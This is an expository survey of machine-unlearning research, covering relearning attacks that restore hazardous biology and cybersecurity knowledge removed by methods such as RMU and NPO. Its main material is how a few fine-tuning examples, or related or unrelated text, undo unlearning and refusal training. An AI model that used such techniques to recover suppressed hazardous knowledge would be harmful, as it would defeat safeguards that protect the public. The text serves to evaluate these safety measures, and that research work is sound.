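# Relearning and extraction attacks on machine unlearning, and the claim that unlearning is impossible

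## What unlearning is meant to do, and what "unlearning is impossible" could mean

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge but keeps the rest of its abilities. Large language models learn from internet text, and one use of unlearning is to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In a series of experiments since 2024, researchers have recovered such knowledge after it appeared to have been removed. People often summarize the results as "unlearning does not work" or "unlearning is impossible".

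Zephyr-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), provides a typical case. It correctly answers 64.4% of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, a public multiple-choice test that stands in for hazardous knowledge. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 29.9% after an unlearning method named RMU was applied, where guessing would give 25%. Training the unlearned model on five examples of the kind of text whose content it should have lost raised its score to 62.4%. Training it instead on ten examples from the material that unlearning should leave alone raised the score to 61.6%. The model's score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, changed by only about a point throughout.

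How serious this failure is depends on the purpose of unlearning, which has changed a good deal since the idea appeared.

### From deleting a person's data to removing a subject

*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) gives several reasons why people might want a computer system to forget. A user worried about privacy may want their records removed. An operator whose anomaly detector has learned from data planted by an attacker needs the detector to forget that data. Deleting the original data is not enough in either case, because the system has already derived other things from it. Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations* connects this work with the 2014 "right to be forgotten" ruling by the European Union's top court. By July 2015, Google said it had received more than 250,000 removal requests.

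This purpose has a clear standard of success. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay. Training a new model from scratch on the retain set alone produces the retrained reference, which cannot have learned anything from the forget set. Unlearning succeeds if nobody can tell the edited model from this reference.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts unlearning methods by how closely they follow that standard. Exact unlearning seeks a model equivalent to the retrained reference. Approximate unlearning tries to remove the forget set's influence statistically, under definitions similar to differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect a trained model. Heuristic unlearning drops the comparison with the retrained reference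 and aims for a model that will not produce content belonging to the forget set.

Exact unlearning is possible for developers who plan for it. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe SISA, a scheme from 2021 that splits the training data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each. To delete data, developers retrain only the sub-models that were trained on it. The scheme needs a special training pipeline and a lot of storage, so it is rarely practical for large language models, and it cannot help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call full retraining generally infeasible for models this large, and outside auditors do not have the proprietary data to do it. The survey therefore restates the goal for language models, which is that the model should no longer memorise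 the forget set and should preserve everything else. That goal is reasonable, but there is no reference model to check the result against.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) applies unlearning to hazardous knowledge. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. The paper argues that a model without the hazardous knowledge could not reveal anything useful for these requests, even if jailbroken.

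This changes the role of the forget set, which in the privacy case is exactly what must be removed. Li and colleagues want to remove knowledge of a whole subject, and the papers in their forget set are only a sample of it. The same facts probably appear elsewhere in the training data, and a model may be able to infer some of them from ordinary biology. Even a model retrained without those papers could therefore know part of what they contain. In *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark built on fictitious authors, a model first learns about the authors through extra training and then has to forget some of them, so researchers can produce a retrained reference by leaving those authors out of the extra training. They can't do this as easily for WMDP because, as *ICCU* (2026) notes, its hazardous knowledge overlaps substantially with what models learn in their original training.

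The move to hazardous knowledge also makes a further distinction matter. Removal means that the information is no longer in the weights. Suppression means that the information is there but harder to reach. Łucki and colleagues put the question in nearly these terms when they ask whether unlearning removes hazardous knowledge or obfuscates it, much as refusal training does. A model with suppressed knowledge can meet the heuristic goal perfectly well, because it does not produce the content. It does not give the protection that Li and colleagues hoped for, because an attacker who finds the right way in still gets the knowledge out. (A formal definition of removal, from Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), comes later, along with the experiments that need it.)

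### How WMDP measures hazardous knowledge

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a public test of 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. It cost more than 200,000 US dollars to develop. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The test is a proxy because publishing questions about real weapons knowledge would itself be dangerous. The writers instead asked about precursors of the hazardous knowledge, closely related knowledge, or single components of it, and removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive.

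Li and colleagues kept 122 of the discarded questions, all in biology, as a private set. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private set as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is some evidence that scores on the public questions track knowledge of the more dangerous material, at least for this model and for multiple-choice answers.

Each prompt contains a question, its four options and the word "Answer", with no worked examples. The scoring program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. The model doesn't have to write a sentence, so it gets a score even if it would refuse to discuss the topic. Łucki and colleagues use this method because they want to detect knowledge that a refusal would hide. However, the method tests only whether a model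 can recognise a right answer, not whether it can explain one or carry out a procedure.

Guessing gives 25% on average. Li and colleagues report that Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% before RMU and 31.2% after, slightly different from Łucki and colleagues' figures, and they describe the result as near random. It is probably still above chance. On 1,273 questions, a pure guesser's score would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, so 29.9% is about four standard deviations above 25%. Some of that gap could come from the model favouring one letter, if the right answers are not spread evenly across the four, and some could be knowledge that survived.

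Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed for malicious use, while a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine its facts into a working plan. The inference from a low score is safe enough for a model that never learned the material, but much weaker for one that someone has deliberately trained to do badly on it. In the Zephyr-7B case, the model scored 29.9% but appears to have kept knowledge that five examples could bring back.

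### What the training does: gradient difference, NPO and RMU

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Training compares these probabilities with real text. If $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the text that follows it, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to $y$ after $x$, then the usual loss is

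$$\ell(x,y;\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The loss is small when the model assigns the real text a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. At each step, the training program calculates which small change in the weights would lower the loss fastest, and makes that change. Fine-tuning applies the same process to a finished model, using a smaller and more specialised dataset. Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model with an unusual loss. A relearning attack, such as the one on Zephyr-7B, also fine-tunes the model, but with the ordinary loss.

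The simplest way to unlearn is to run training backwards on the forget set, so that each step raises the loss. Researchers call this gradient ascent. On its own it tends to wreck the model's other abilities, and so gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{\mathrm{GD}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_F\big[\ell(x,y;\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_R\big[\ell(x,y;\theta)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_F$ is the average over the forget set and $\mathbb{E}_R$ the average over the retain set. Training lowers $L_{\mathrm{GD}}$, and because the forget term has a minus sign, this raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the loss on the retain set low. *TOFU* credits the method to 2022 work by Liu and colleagues. The method's weakness is that the forget term has no lower bound. Training can always reduce $L_{\mathrm{GD}}$ further by making the forgotten text even less likely, and the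 damage can spread to knowledge unrelated to the forget set.

Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO, puts in a floor. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) derives it from Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats every answer in the forget set as a rejected response and leaves out the preferred one. Its loss is

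$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\big[\log\big(1 + r^{\beta}\big)\big], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning, so $r$ measures how likely the unwanted answer is now relative to the start, when $r$ equals 1. As training makes the answer less likely, $r$ and the loss both fall towards 0, and the loss cannot go below 0. The positive number $\beta$ controls how soon training pushes less strongly to lower the answer's probability.

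The gradient of this loss shows the effect of the floor. For each example, NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. This factor is 1 at the start, so the two methods begin alike. With $\beta = 1$, the factor falls to about 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely, and to about 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. NPO in effect stops pushing on answers that it has already made much less likely. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the factor stays near 1 for longer and NPO becomes gradient ascent, as Lizzo and Heck also point out. In practice researchers often add a retain term, as Łucki and colleagues did. The NPO loss only makes one response less probable than before and, as *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) observes, does not specify what the model should answer instead.

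RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, leaves the output probabilities alone and works inside the model. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. Li and colleagues pick one fairly early layer and train the model with the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_F\big[\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_0(t) \rVert^2\big].$$

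Here $t$ is a token, and the averages now run over the tokens in each set. $M_\theta(t)$ denotes the activations at the chosen layer of the model being trained, and $M_0(t)$ denotes those at the same layer of a frozen copy of the original. The unit vector $u$ points in a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far along that direction the target lies, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is a squared distance. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two parts.

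The first part pushes the activations on hazardous text towards one meaningless point, far from where they would normally be. Later layers then receive oversized, irrelevant input that they have trouble using. The second part penalises any change to the activations on ordinary text. An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered the activations in a direction meant to make them resemble a novice's. When Li and colleagues tested the method's components, they found that the direction contributed nothing and the effect came entirely from the size of the push, so they replaced the direction with a random one.

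For biology, the forget set was the PubMed papers the question writers had used. The method did not train on the test questions. Li and colleagues also collected general biology papers as a retain set, but RMU did better with unrelated Wikipedia text, because retain data too close to the forget set let the model relearn what it had lost. Training on ten retain-set examples later had a similar effect on Zephyr-7B.

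RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score by one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is chance level, and its computer security score fell from 65% to 45%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method removes introductory knowledge in both fields, which a student or a defender might want.

None of these three losses measures whether the information is still in the weights. Gradient difference and NPO reward a low probability for certain text. RMU rewards scrambled activations at one layer and changes the weights of only three layers, so whatever the other layers stored is still there. Training can reach a very good value of any of these losses by removing the information or by suppressing it, and suppression may well be the smaller change. Li and colleagues wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and reported in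 an appendix that fine-tuning on the forget set restored the lost cybersecurity performance. They did not think this defeated their purpose, because they had in mind companies that keep their weights private.

### Three readings of the slogan

Someone who says that unlearning does not work may be making any of three claims, and people can agree about the experiments but still disagree about these claims.

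The most modest meaning is that the methods researchers have tested left the information in the weights. This is a diagnostic claim, since it says what went wrong in particular models. Evidence for it has to show that the knowledge can be recovered by a method that could not have taught it to the model. Łucki and colleagues therefore count unlearning as failed if there is even one way to recover significant accuracy either without changing the weights or by changing them with data that has little or nothing to do with the missing knowledge. By this measure, the ten retain-set examples are stronger evidence than the five forget-set examples, even though the forget-set examples gave the higher score, because forget-set text might teach some of the answers directly.

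Such evidence is weaker if the attack supplies more information than it seems to, or if the training teaches the model how to handle the test rather than the subject. Feng and colleagues raise both objections, and argue that current evaluations can overstate the success of unlearning as well as understate it. The natural control is to run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge and see how much its score rises. A failed attack is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because an attack nobody has tried yet might still recover it.

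The impossibility claim is much stronger. It holds that no edit after training can remove the information without using too much computing power or losing too much of the model's other abilities. Without these limits the claim is plainly false, because a developer could always retrain from scratch without the data, and one who prepares in advance can use SISA to do so with less computation. The claim therefore has to be about models trained in the ordinary way, and it has to specify how much computation or loss of ability is too much. RMU, for example, weakens a model's abilities in virology, and whether that loss is acceptable depends on who uses the model.

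The claim that unlearning is impossible becomes more believable as more methods are broken, especially if some were designed to withstand the attacks that broke earlier ones, but no number of broken methods can prove it. A mathematical proof could establish the claim for the models and definitions it assumes, and its relevance to real language models would depend on how well those assumptions fit them. A single method would refute the claim if it removed knowledge and withstood serious attempts to recover it, without badly damaging the rest of the model.

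The third claim is that unlearning is worthless as a safeguard. Whether this is true depends on the situation as much as the model: who the attackers are, whether they can change the weights or only send prompts, how much effort they will spend, and what other protections are in place. Judging the claim requires knowing how much harder a model is to attack after unlearning than if it had been left alone or given refusal training. Łucki and colleagues ran most of their attacks on a refusal-trained model too, which makes the comparison with refusal training possible. Judging the claim also requires knowing what legitimate users would lose and how unlearning would be combined with other safeguards. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning as one measure among several, with ordinary users getting the unlearned model and approved researchers the full one.

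The diagnostic claim does not settle the safeguard claim. Suppressing knowledge may protect well enough against people who can only type prompts, if the prompts that recover it are hard to find. True removal would not guarantee a good safeguard either, because anyone with the weights and enough suitable papers can train the model on the subject again, however thoroughly the knowledge was removed. Li and colleagues raise this objection to the rival approach of filtering hazardous text out of the training data, and it applies equally to a perfect unlearning method. Removal would change how much training is needed, and five examples is a small amount.

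## Experiments that fine-tune an unlearned model on a few examples

A relearning attack can show that an unlearned model kept its knowledge, but only if the new training data could not have taught the model that knowledge. Most of the work in designing such an experiment goes into making sure of this, and studies got better at it over the course of 2024.

### The "Who's Harry Potter" model

One of the earliest tests used a model trained to forget Harry Potter. In 2023 Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, on text in which generic content replaced terms from the novels. They scored the edited model, "Who's Harry Potter", on Familiarity, a measure in which a model completes passages about Harry Potter's world and GPT-4 rates how much knowledge of that world the completions show. It scored 77% lower than Llama-2.

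In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the unlearned model and Llama-2 on excerpts from the first three novels, once with 800 sentences and once with 8,000, or about 1% and 10% of the whole series. The larger set brought the unlearned model's Familiarity close to Llama-2's score before fine-tuning, although Llama-2 still scored higher after fine-tuning on the same excerpts.

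This is fairly weak evidence that the knowledge had survived, because 8,000 sentences from the novels can teach a model a good deal about Harry Potter. Hu and colleagues later pointed out that the excerpts state the answers to some of the test prompts, such as one about who Harry's friends are.

Familiarity also favours this unlearning method, because a model gets a high score by producing terms from the novels, which Eldan and Russinovich had trained theirs to avoid. Lynch and colleagues also tested the unlearned model on trivia questions. Without any fine-tuning, it did better than Llama-2 on short answers and only slightly worse on questions with two options, so much of the knowledge did not need relearning. The unlearned model had also become less familiar with some related subjects, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films.

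### Relearning from text that leaves out the answers

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) added the rule that the relearning text must not contain the answer to any test question. The attacker can fine-tune the unlearned model, either with its weights or through a company's fine-tuning service, but doesn't have the original model or the complete forget set.

Their cleanest experiment uses the fictional authors in TOFU. They took Phi-1.5, a small open model, and used gradient ascent to unlearn 200 question-and-answer pairs about ten of these authors. They then fine-tuned it on pairs that left out one of an author's books, and tested whether it could name that book. One author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". When asked to complete the pair, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After relearning from text that named only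 the first book, it answered "Le Petit Sultan" again. The title must have been in the weights, because the model could not have inferred a fictional book's title from general knowledge.

In a second version, they trained Llama-2-7B on Harry Potter text and then unlearned that text with Eldan and Russinovich's method. Fine-tuning on passages without the words "Hermione" or "Granger" made the model produce her name again. In both versions, the attack recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time after light unlearning. Recovery was harder after more extensive unlearning, and longer relearning did not always help.

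A novel's exact wording is even harder to infer from other text. Hu and colleagues made Llama-2-7B-Chat memorise an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, unlearned the excerpt, and fine-tuned the model on general facts about three main characters. They then gave it the first halves of fifteen 80-word passages. The relearned model's completions overlapped with Rowling's text significantly more than the unlearned model's did, especially after unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO.

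One experiment on hazardous knowledge used Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B models that had unlearned the WMDP forget sets. The relearning text consisted of general paragraphs, based on public articles, about the topics of 15 test questions. The models then had to write replies to 70 WMDP questions with the answer options removed. A language model graded each reply from 1 to 10. For a model unlearned with gradient ascent, relearning raised the average grade from 1.27, which means that most replies had received the lowest grade, to 6.2.

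Other methods gave similar results. In one set of runs, the unlearning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 on this test. Gradient difference lowered the score to 1.09, and relearning raised it to 5.2. With NPO, the score fell to 1 and rose to 5.08 after relearning.

Some of the rise on this scale probably comes from the return of fluent writing rather than recovered knowledge, because the unlearned models often wrote broken text, which a judge will mark down whatever the model knows. In one published example, the unlearned model answered a question about influenza with garbled words and scored 1. The original model scored 8 for a reply that began by saying it was not capable of engineering viruses, and the relearned model also scored 8. The invented book titles are therefore better evidence of suppression than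 the WMDP scores, though WMDP covers more dangerous material. With RMU, relearning easily restored the model's multiple-choice answers, but Hu and colleagues could not get it to complete sentences.

Their explanation of why part of a text can bring back the rest starts from the form of the unlearning loss. For a text $x$ made up of tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, most methods train on something like

$$L_u(x;\theta) = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=2}^{|x|} \ell_u(x_i \mid x_{<i};\theta),$$

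where $x_{<i}$ is everything before token $i$, and $\ell_u$ is a penalty that depends on the method. Minimising this loss makes each token less likely to follow the ones before it. It does not remove the associations between different parts of the text. If later training makes the first part likely again, the model may carry on into the second part as it used to.

They tested the idea on lists of common first names. They trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next, they fine-tuned it on fragments that stopped at "Anthony". As the model became more likely to produce "Anthony", it also became more likely to produce "Mark", although this fine-tuning never trained it on "Mark". After the longest relearning run, the model produced the pair for all 100 test prompts if the pair had occurred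 seven times in the original data, for 97 if five times, for 23 if three times and for none if only once. Strong associations were much easier to revive than weak ones, at least in this artificial setting.

### Ten examples of general biology

The relearning text in those experiments was still closely related to the missing knowledge. Łucki and colleagues used less closely related text, the general biology papers in WMDP's retain set. They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B: the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, one unlearned with NPO plus a retain term, and a baseline trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to refuse questions about the hazardous topics.

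The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, except in the last row, which gives accuracy on MMLU. The original model scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions and 58.1% on MMLU.

| | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
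| After 1,000 retain-set examples | fully restored | fully restored | fully restored |
| MMLU before the attack | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

Fine-tuning the RMU model on ten retain-set examples raised its accuracy by 31.7 percentage points, or about 400 more correct answers out of 1,273. The simplest explanation is that the model still contained the answers and the training removed whatever was blocking them. Ten passages of general biology cannot contain 400 answers about something else, and they probably did not teach the model how to take a multiple-choice test, because its MMLU score shows that it could already do so.

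This argument can be put in terms of information theory. Let $K$ be the removed knowledge, $\theta_u$ the unlearned weights, $D'$ the relearning data and $\theta'$ the weights after relearning. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much $A$ tells us about $B$. Since the relearned weights are computed from the unlearned weights and the new data, with nothing else that depends on $K$,

$$I(K;\theta') \le I(K;\theta_u) + I(K;D' \mid \theta_u).$$

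The last term is the information the new data adds about $K$, given the unlearned weights. If it is close to zero, any knowledge in the relearned model must have been in the unlearned model too. Łucki and colleagues chose their data for this reason, describing it as having very low mutual information with the missing knowledge. They infer this from how the WMDP papers were sorted into forget and retain sets, but general biology papers could overlap a little with the hazardous subject. This overlap is a minor concern with ten examples and a larger one with a thousand.

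The comparison between columns is less certain than the recovery itself, because the relearning data came in different forms. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on plain text, but they fine-tuned the NPO and DPO models on multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from the same kinds of paper. They had also used questions of this form to create those two models, so the relearning examples may have reversed a tendency to avoid or refuse such questions. That would still be evidence of suppression, but the effect might have been larger or smaller with plain text.

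With that caution, NPO resisted relearning best in biology. It regained about half of its lost accuracy after fine-tuning on the five forget-set examples and two thirds after the ten retain-set examples, while RMU regained more than 90% in both cases. Łucki and colleagues saw "signs of deep unlearning" in NPO's results. I think this reads too much into them, because a thousand retain-set examples also restored the NPO model, which suggests the knowledge was still there but harder to reach. NPO also lowered the MMLU score by six points, compared with one for RMU.

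NPO's advantage over refusal training mostly disappears in cybersecurity. Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples raised NPO's score from 32.7% to 40.0%, DPO's from 33.5% to 40.0% and RMU's from 27.7% to 41.7%, compared with 42.6% for the original model. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that these results are more volatile because the gap between the original and unlearned scores is smaller.

RMU gave less protection against these small fine-tuning attacks than refusal training did (the DPO column), although RMU also did much less damage to the model's general ability. This matters for whether unlearning is useful as a safeguard, because unlearning was supposed to be sturdier than refusal training. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo refusal training. The paper's other attacks, which work through prompts and internal activations, are covered later.

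RMU's weakness makes sense given how it works. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied variants of RMU that add a chosen direction to the model's activations on hazardous text. Adding a random direction lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP score from 54.4% to 25.6%. Adding a direction associated with truthfulness lowered it to 28.2% and also made the model more accurate on a test of truthfulness. Training the model to delete a random direction from its activations lowered the WMDP score only to 50.2%.

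The direction of the added push hardly affects how far the score falls, as Li and colleagues had found with RMU itself. A relearning attack may therefore only have to teach the model to stop adding the push, rather than reteach it any biology, and a few examples could be enough for that. This link to relearning is an inference from the results of Dang and colleagues, who designed these variants to study side effects on behaviour, not to make unlearning more robust.

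### Forgetting that fine-tuning did not reverse

The 2024 results might suggest that fine-tuning always brings the knowledge back. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, looked for the conditions under which it fails. Write $E(\theta,T)$ for the accuracy of a model with weights $\theta$ on a task $T$, and let $\theta_0$, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ be the original, unlearned and relearned weights. They measure the loss after unlearning and the loss that remains after relearning:

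$$\Delta_u(T) = E(\theta_0,T) - E(\theta_u,T), \qquad \Delta_r(T) = E(\theta_0,T) - E(\theta_r,T).$$

Forgetting is catastrophic if $\Delta_u$ is large on the retain set as well as the forget set. It is reversible if relearning brings $\Delta_r$ on the forget set back to about zero. Unlearning aims for forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic. The definitions don't specify how large a loss must be, and Xu and colleagues say precise thresholds are hard to set.

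The forget sets in the simpler experiments contained research abstracts and computer code. Yi-6B, an open model, had an accuracy of 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. After 100 consecutive unlearning requests using gradient ascent, these fell to 9.1% and 6.2%, but fine-tuning on the forget set brought them back to 80.0% and 65.0%. With a learning rate six times higher, both scores fell to zero and recovered only to about 2%, so the forgetting was irreversible but the model was also destroyed.

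After relearning on the forget set, the model scored 80.0% on that same set, slightly above its original score. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning may improve the model's internal representations. A simpler possibility is that relearning taught the model some of the test material, which is a risk whenever a model is tested on the data it relearned from. Giving the original model the same extra training would help to distinguish between these explanations.

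Their comparison of relearning data is more informative. They started with a Yi-6B model whose forget-set accuracy had fallen to zero after 100 requests, and varied the source and amount of relearning data. The amounts are percentages of the forget set's size, and the scores are accuracy on the forget set.

| Amount of relearning data | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
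| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Fine-tuning the unlearned model on a tenth of the forget set restored most of its accuracy on the whole set. The same amount of unrelated data restored none, but a larger amount eventually restored most of it. Testing only the smaller amount would have suggested that unrelated data does not work, and perhaps that the knowledge was gone. Jailbreak prompts, paraphrased prompts, worked examples in the prompt and storing the weights at lower precision would have been just as misleading, since each left this model's accuracy at or below 0.03%.

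Xu and colleagues came closest to the ideal kind of forgetting with WAGLE, a 2024 method that updates only the weights it identifies as most influential. They combined it with gradient difference, sent 50 requests, and then fine-tuned the unlearned model on either retain-set data half the size of the forget set or an equal amount of unrelated data. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the original, unlearned and relearned models, in that order.

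| Model | Relearning data | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | Retain set | 78.9%, 37.8%, 46.9% | 65.5%, 55.9%, 58.3% |
| Yi-6B | Unrelated | 78.9%, 27.8%, 31.5% | 65.5%, 51.4%, 53.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Unrelated | 78.3%, 48.5%, 53.2% | 63.0%, 56.5%, 59.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Unrelated | 76.4%, 42.6%, 49.8% | 63.5%, 53.5%, 56.2% |

In all four rows, relearning restored less than a quarter of the lost accuracy on the forget set. This is an exception to the pattern of 2024 and appears in three different models, but it is not yet a success for unlearning. Retain-set accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points, a large loss for a result called non-catastrophic. The attacks were also weak. The WAGLE results cover only relearning on retain-set and unrelated data, whereas in the main experiments, with other unlearning methods, 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Xu and colleagues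 themselves call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible".

They also looked for a sign of reversibility that would be visible before any attack. For each layer, they found the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most and measured how far the average activation had moved in that plane. In the Yi-6B runs with 100 gradient ascent requests, this distance, averaged over all layers, was about 12 at the learning rate that allowed recovery and about 133 at the one that did not. Relearning reduced these distances to 1.4 and 105, respectively.

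Their explanation is that a small change to the weights near the output can wreck a model's accuracy while leaving its internal representations almost intact, and this damage is easy to repair. Large changes spread over many layers compound and are much harder to undo.

The distance does not work as a general test of removal because it cannot safely rank different methods, even on the same model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a gradient ascent run with a distance of 2.56 recovered from 0% to 77.2%, while an NPO run with a distance of 1.26 recovered from 20.6% to 43.6%. Within one method, a larger distance may well mean less recovery.

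### Why unrelated data works in some experiments and not in others

Fine-tuning on ten "unrelated" examples restored nearly all of Zephyr-7B's lost biology score, while unrelated data had very little effect on the WAGLE models. Several differences between the experiments, alone or together, could explain the different results.

The word "unrelated" covers very different kinds of text. Łucki and colleagues used a retain set that, like the forget set, contains biology papers. It leaves out the hazardous facts but shares the forget set's field, vocabulary and writing style. Xu and colleagues used unrelated data consisting of general text chosen to be unlike the forget set. When they compared sources, retain-set data worked modestly better than unrelated data at every amount.

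Xu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Yang and colleagues suggesting that recovery may depend more on similar syntax than on a shared topic. On this view, fine-tuning on harmless text restores forgotten content because the text's sentences are built like the ones the model was trained to avoid. Once the model starts producing sentences of that form again, the forgotten content can reappear in them. This would fit the NPO and DPO results on Zephyr-7B, where the relearning examples were multiple-choice questions just like those used to suppress the answers.

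The experiment with first names gives some support to this idea. Hu and colleagues tried several kinds of relearning text and counted how often the pair "Anthony Mark" came back. English text ending in "Anthony" restored it every time. English women's names, which have the same form as the forgotten lists but different content, restored it 20% of the time. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it 9% of the time, no better than gibberish. The familiar form therefore had some effect without the key word, but neither was nearly as effective alone as both were together, so this result does not support an explanation based on form alone.

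The unlearned models were also damaged in different ways. RMU left Zephyr-7B's general ability almost untouched, so relearning only had to restore access to one subject. The Yi-6B model in the comparison of sources could no longer do anything with the forget set, and the same gradient ascent procedure at a slightly lower learning rate had nearly wiped out its retain-set accuracy. Relearning probably had to repair the model's general command of language before the model could show any particular knowledge. That would explain why unrelated data had no effect in small amounts but helped a lot in larger ones. The TOFU and Harry Potter experiments fit this explanation, since recovery became harder as the unlearning went further.

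How easily unlearning can be reversed may depend more on which weights change, and by how much, than on how many. Hu and colleagues warn that unlearning with LoRA, which trains few weights, makes a model more susceptible to relearning. But WAGLE also restricts which weights it updates, and its models best resisted fine-tuning on unrelated data.

An experiment could separate these explanations by fine-tuning one unlearned model on equal amounts of text that vary independently in topic and form. The experimenters would also need to repeat it on models with different degrees of damage.

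## Experiments that retrain on some removed facts and test others

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on its forget set may teach it the facts again, which is why Łucki and colleagues also used text from outside the forget set. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger instead fine-tune an unlearned model on some of the facts in the forget set and test it on others that can't be inferred from them.

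Researchers were dissatisfied with an older measure, relearning time, which counts how many training steps an unlearned model needs to regain its accuracy. Interpreting the count requires comparing it with the count for a model that never had the knowledge, and training such a model from scratch is very expensive. A method that only slows fine-tuning would also score well, even if it removed no knowledge.

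### Four fifths for the attacker and one fifth for the test

The Years dataset contains major events of the 20th century and their dates. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. An attacker then retrains the model on the first date. This can't teach the model when Pac-Man came out, so if it can now correctly date Pac-Man and many other unlearned events that it wasn't retrained on, the dates were still in the weights.

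The experiments use hundreds of independent facts, so someone who knew all but one still could not guess the last. The developer unlearns the whole set. The experimenters then divide it into five equal parts, give the attacker four of them ($T$) and the model's weights, and keep the fifth ($V$) for the test. The attacker fine-tunes the model on $T$, which is called Retraining on T, or RTT. This should work on suppressed knowledge because unlearning treated all the facts alike. If the model has learned a general tendency not to give dates, fine-tuning on the dates in $T$ should weaken that tendency for $V$ too.

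The argument depends on the facts being independent. In the inequality from the previous section, the answers to $V$ now replace the removed knowledge and $T$ replaces the relearning data, so independence keeps the last term close to zero. WMDP does not meet this condition, because some of its questions rely on the same piece of information and others test a skill by varying a single template. Deeb and Roger aggressively filtered out both kinds, keeping 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. They also sorted the subjects in MMLU into ten categories that share little information, gave the attacker four of them, and tested on a fifth.

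Their last dataset, Random Birthdays, pairs invented names with random birth years, as in "Aidan Li was born in 1965". The invented authors in *TOFU* inspired it. The facts should be independent because a random generator produced them. No model already knows these birthdays, so Deeb and Roger first had to teach them by fine-tuning, and that step mattered a great deal.

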